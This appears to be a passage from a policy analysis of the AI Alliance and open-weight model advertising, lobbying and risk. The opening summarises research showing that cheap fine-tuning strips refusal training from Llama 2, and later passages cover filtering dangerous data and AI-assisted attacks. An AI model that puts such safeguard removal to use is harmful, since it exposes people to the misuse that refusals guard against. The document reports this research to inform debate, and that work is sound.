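Safeguards are easy to remove because developers usually add them late. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can continue the training with examples in which the model complies. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests. Meta, a founder of the alliance, had developed the model, and weeks later the alliance counted it among its members' open models. However, the experiment did not show that the model's answers would help anyone do harm they could not have done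 otherwise.

The marginal-risk argument originated in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open models or ordinary tools. To estimate it, an analyst describes a specific threat and works out how serious it would be without open models, given existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add to the threat, and asks how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk.

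A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals can already write them and filters stop most of them. It adds more if it lets one criminal write a personal email to each of a million people. Kapoor and colleagues found the existing research too thin to estimate the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, which does not mean the risk is small.

In 2024 the alliance advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, to base regulation on independent research into marginal risk, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

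The test's weakness is that the baseline moves. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, each release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, illustrates both the test and the problem. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added only slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models. These results supported releasing gpt-oss, which then became part of the baseline for the next model.

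Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on biological-threat texts, far more than models with conventional safeguards could. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

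A larger and more recent case is less encouraging. The Chinese company Moonshot, which was not among the alliance's founders, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it relies on ordinary programming skills, which a developer wants its model to have.

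There is now some evidence of real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

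Both sides can cite this account. The use of resold access suggests that some attackers would have managed without open models. But the low cost of open models is a marginal risk when it lets people attack more targets, and a downloaded model can't be shut down the way a resold account can. The centre's findings, as CyberScoop reported them, do not separate attacks using open models from those using resold access, so they can't show how much of the rise came from open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise, since Moonshot published the weights only in November.

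Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. In the letter published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), IBM, Meta and 23 other organisations conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside teams can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. The attacks in Britain only weakly support the first argument, because most victims seem to have needed ordinary precautions more than a powerful model.

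The point about scrutiny is stronger. Lermen and colleagues could test Llama 2 as they did because they had its weights, and MLCommons, an alliance member, told the NTIA that open weights help researchers develop safety benchmarks. The comparison with open-source software is limited, though, because software users have good reason to install a version that fixes a flaw, while someone who wants a model for its weak safeguards will keep the old one.

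LeCun's main argument is about power. At a United Nations event in June 2026, he predicted that AI would come to mediate people's whole digital lives. He said that control of it by a few American and Chinese companies would be "very dangerous" for cultural diversity, democracy and human rights, according to *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica also argued that only open models would let their countries be more than consumers of AI. Concentrated control is a separate danger from misuse, so this argument doesn't answer the objection about misuse, and someone who accepts both must still decide which danger is worse for a particular model.

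### What counts as open

The dispute over the word "open" has mostly been about Meta. In *Meta's LLaMa 2 license is not Open Source* (2023), Stefano Maffulli, then director of the Open Source Initiative, objected that Llama 2's licence required companies above a certain number of users to get Meta's permission, and that its acceptable-use policy banned certain purposes.

Under the Initiative's long-standing rules for software, a licence may not discriminate against any group of users or field of activity. A ban on using Llama for weapons breaks this rule, even if the ban is sensible. From Llama 3.2 onwards, Meta's licences also denied people and companies based in the European Union the right to use its image-reading models.

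In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rated more than 40 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, documentation and licences. They found that many so-called open-source models were open-weight at best. They called this open-washing, or claiming to be open while withholding the data, code or permissions that openness requires. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, so a company could gain lighter regulation by calling its model open source without disclosing what others need to check its work.

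Widder, Whittaker and West argued more broadly in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that even a fully open model leaves most people dependent on a few large companies for computing power, data and development tools. Outsiders who improve an open model may strengthen the company that released it, since their work fits its products. This argument challenges the expectation that open weights alone will spread power more widely. It is less of a problem for Project Tapestry, in which many institutions would share the training.

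Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists. A spokesperson told The Verge that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models (Robison, *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*, 2024). Meta has also defended its restrictions as a way to keep people safe. That defence fits the acceptable-use policy better than the limit on user numbers, which would mainly affect Meta's largest competitors.

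IBM has taken a different approach with its own Granite models. It had not released the weights of its Granite language models when the alliance launched, but in May 2024 it began publishing Granite models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change, sell and share them for any purpose, provided they keep the required notices. The licence alone does not make Granite open-source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also covers code and data.

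The alliance has tended to overlook this difference between its founders. In a 2024 statement on the NTIA's final report, it listed Granite and Llama together as "open foundation models". In a March 2025 submission to the US government, the AI Alliance (2025) called it "premature" to adopt a formal definition of open-source AI, more than four months after the Initiative had published one. The alliance used "open" for models whose weights are public under a permissive licence that allows research and commercial use, and said nothing about data or code.

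Keeping a model's training data secret weakens some of the alliance's claims about open models more than others. A small business can still save money by using the model, but a researcher trying to find out why it makes a particular error may need the data.

### Commercial interests

IBM and Meta both stand to gain if open models spread and governments regulate them lightly. IBM sells software, computing and consulting to companies that want to run AI themselves, and it owns Red Hat, whose business is based on open-source software. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that releasing models would not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business.

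The alliance's policy work has largely matched these interests. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The AI Alliance supported a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open-source developers and make start-ups more reliant on closed systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

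In its March 2025 submission the alliance asked for specific help from the US government:

- no export controls on open models
- federal purchasing rules that favour open models where feasible
- a permanent national research resource to give universities and others access to computing power

The last of these would benefit academics directly. The economic case for the others was weaker than it looked. The alliance cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise annual US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points and a McKinsey estimate of trillions of dollars in new value, but both estimates cover AI in general and do not show how much of the benefit depends on models being open.

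The alliance next opposed New York's RAISE Act, a bill on safety at companies that develop the most advanced models. In June 2025 the AI Alliance Association (2025) wrote to the state's legislative leaders that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open-source models. It objected to measuring danger by training computation, since smaller models keep becoming more capable. This criticism is reasonable, though the association did not propose another measure.

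The association's main complaint was that developers of open models would be liable for harms they cannot prevent, because other people control how the models are used. Safety critics worry about the same loss of control. The association treated it as a reason to hold developers less responsible, but a critic could answer that developers chose to give up control by releasing the weights.

Field's article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025) is the clearest criticism of the alliance itself. Field described an alliance advertising campaign against the bill, estimated to have cost $17,000 to $25,000, and criticised the alliance's university members as part of the opposition. The campaign was much smaller than the wider lobbying effort, which the San Francisco Public Press described as a multimillion-dollar effort funded by Californian technology interests.

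Governor Kathy Hochul got the bill rewritten with a weaker Californian law as its base, but legislators won back some stronger measures, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The version she signed requires developers to prepare safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that developers will also be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable. The alliance had opposed this kind of liability, so it did not get everything it wanted. Neither article shows how much its campaign contributed to the rewriting.

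### Meta's changes of course

Meta's releases suggest its support for openness depends on circumstances. It offered the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, for non-commercial use only, and the weights soon leaked. It released Llama 2 to businesses that July and kept publishing weights through Llama 4 in April 2025. Three months later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then withheld the weights of its first Muse Spark model.

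Meta changed direction again in August 2026, when Zuckerberg announced that it would open Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models, and several models called Muse Glimmer, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026). He wanted American open models to compete with foreign ones and asked Washington to ease the restrictions on training data, but he opposed limiting access to foreign open models. He called the release open source, but that alone doesn't show that it meets the Initiative's definition.

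A company might reasonably close one model because it is more dangerous and open the next because it has better safeguards. It might also make both decisions to keep up with competitors. Zuckerberg gave safety reasons for caution in 2025 and mostly competitive reasons for opening Muse Spark 1.2, so safety and competition probably both played a part.

The announcement came about two weeks after the July letter, whose signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to fund shared computing and datasets. Neither the alliance nor any university was among the 25 original signatories, but at least six of the alliance's founding members were, including IBM and Meta. Shepard (2026) noted that Nvidia, which led the effort, would sell more chips if open models spread.

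Developers of closed models have interests too, since they would gain from a crackdown on open ones. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter when it appeared. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI signed later, and Amazon is on the longer list of signatories published by Microsoft. A company's business does not reliably predict its position, because companies that sell closed models may also sell computing power or release open models.

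A company's commercial interest in open models is a reason to check whether it has left out inconvenient evidence and to look for studies by people without the same stake, but it does not make the company's argument false. Whether open models help researchers find flaws does not depend on what Nvidia earns from them. The NTIA concluded in 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act. The alliance welcomed that conclusion and quoted both parts of it. Because the NTIA had no models to sell, its view is better support for openness than the July letter, but it reached that view two years before the attacks reported in Britain.

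### What this means for a university member

A university that joins the alliance lends its name to this advocacy, whether or not it has a say in it. In the SB 1047 statement, issued before it split into two bodies, the alliance wrote as "We, members of the AI Alliance". It named no individual members and did not say whether it had consulted them. Six months later, in the March 2025 submission, it added that its views were not meant to reflect those of any particular member. The association left this disclaimer out of its RAISE Act letter and claimed to represent "academic experts" among others.

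The split has made responsibility somewhat clearer. The AI Alliance explains in its help centre that the AI Alliance Association acts independently and that its members shape its policy positions. Yet on its recruitment page, the association advertises "200+ member organizations", the figure for the whole alliance. A university that belongs only to the research body can therefore add weight to lobbying that it does not fund or vote on.

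A British university could support open research and still object to some of that lobbying. In March 2025 the alliance urged the US government to bring global AI policies into line with American practice and to secure American influence over standards bodies.

Members can also state their own positions. MLCommons sent the NTIA its own comments, saying the market had room for both open and closed models. A university that stays silent has neither endorsed nor rejected the alliance's position. A critic trying to show that a university opposed the RAISE Act, for example, would need a statement or signature from the university, or evidence that it helped run or pay for the campaign.
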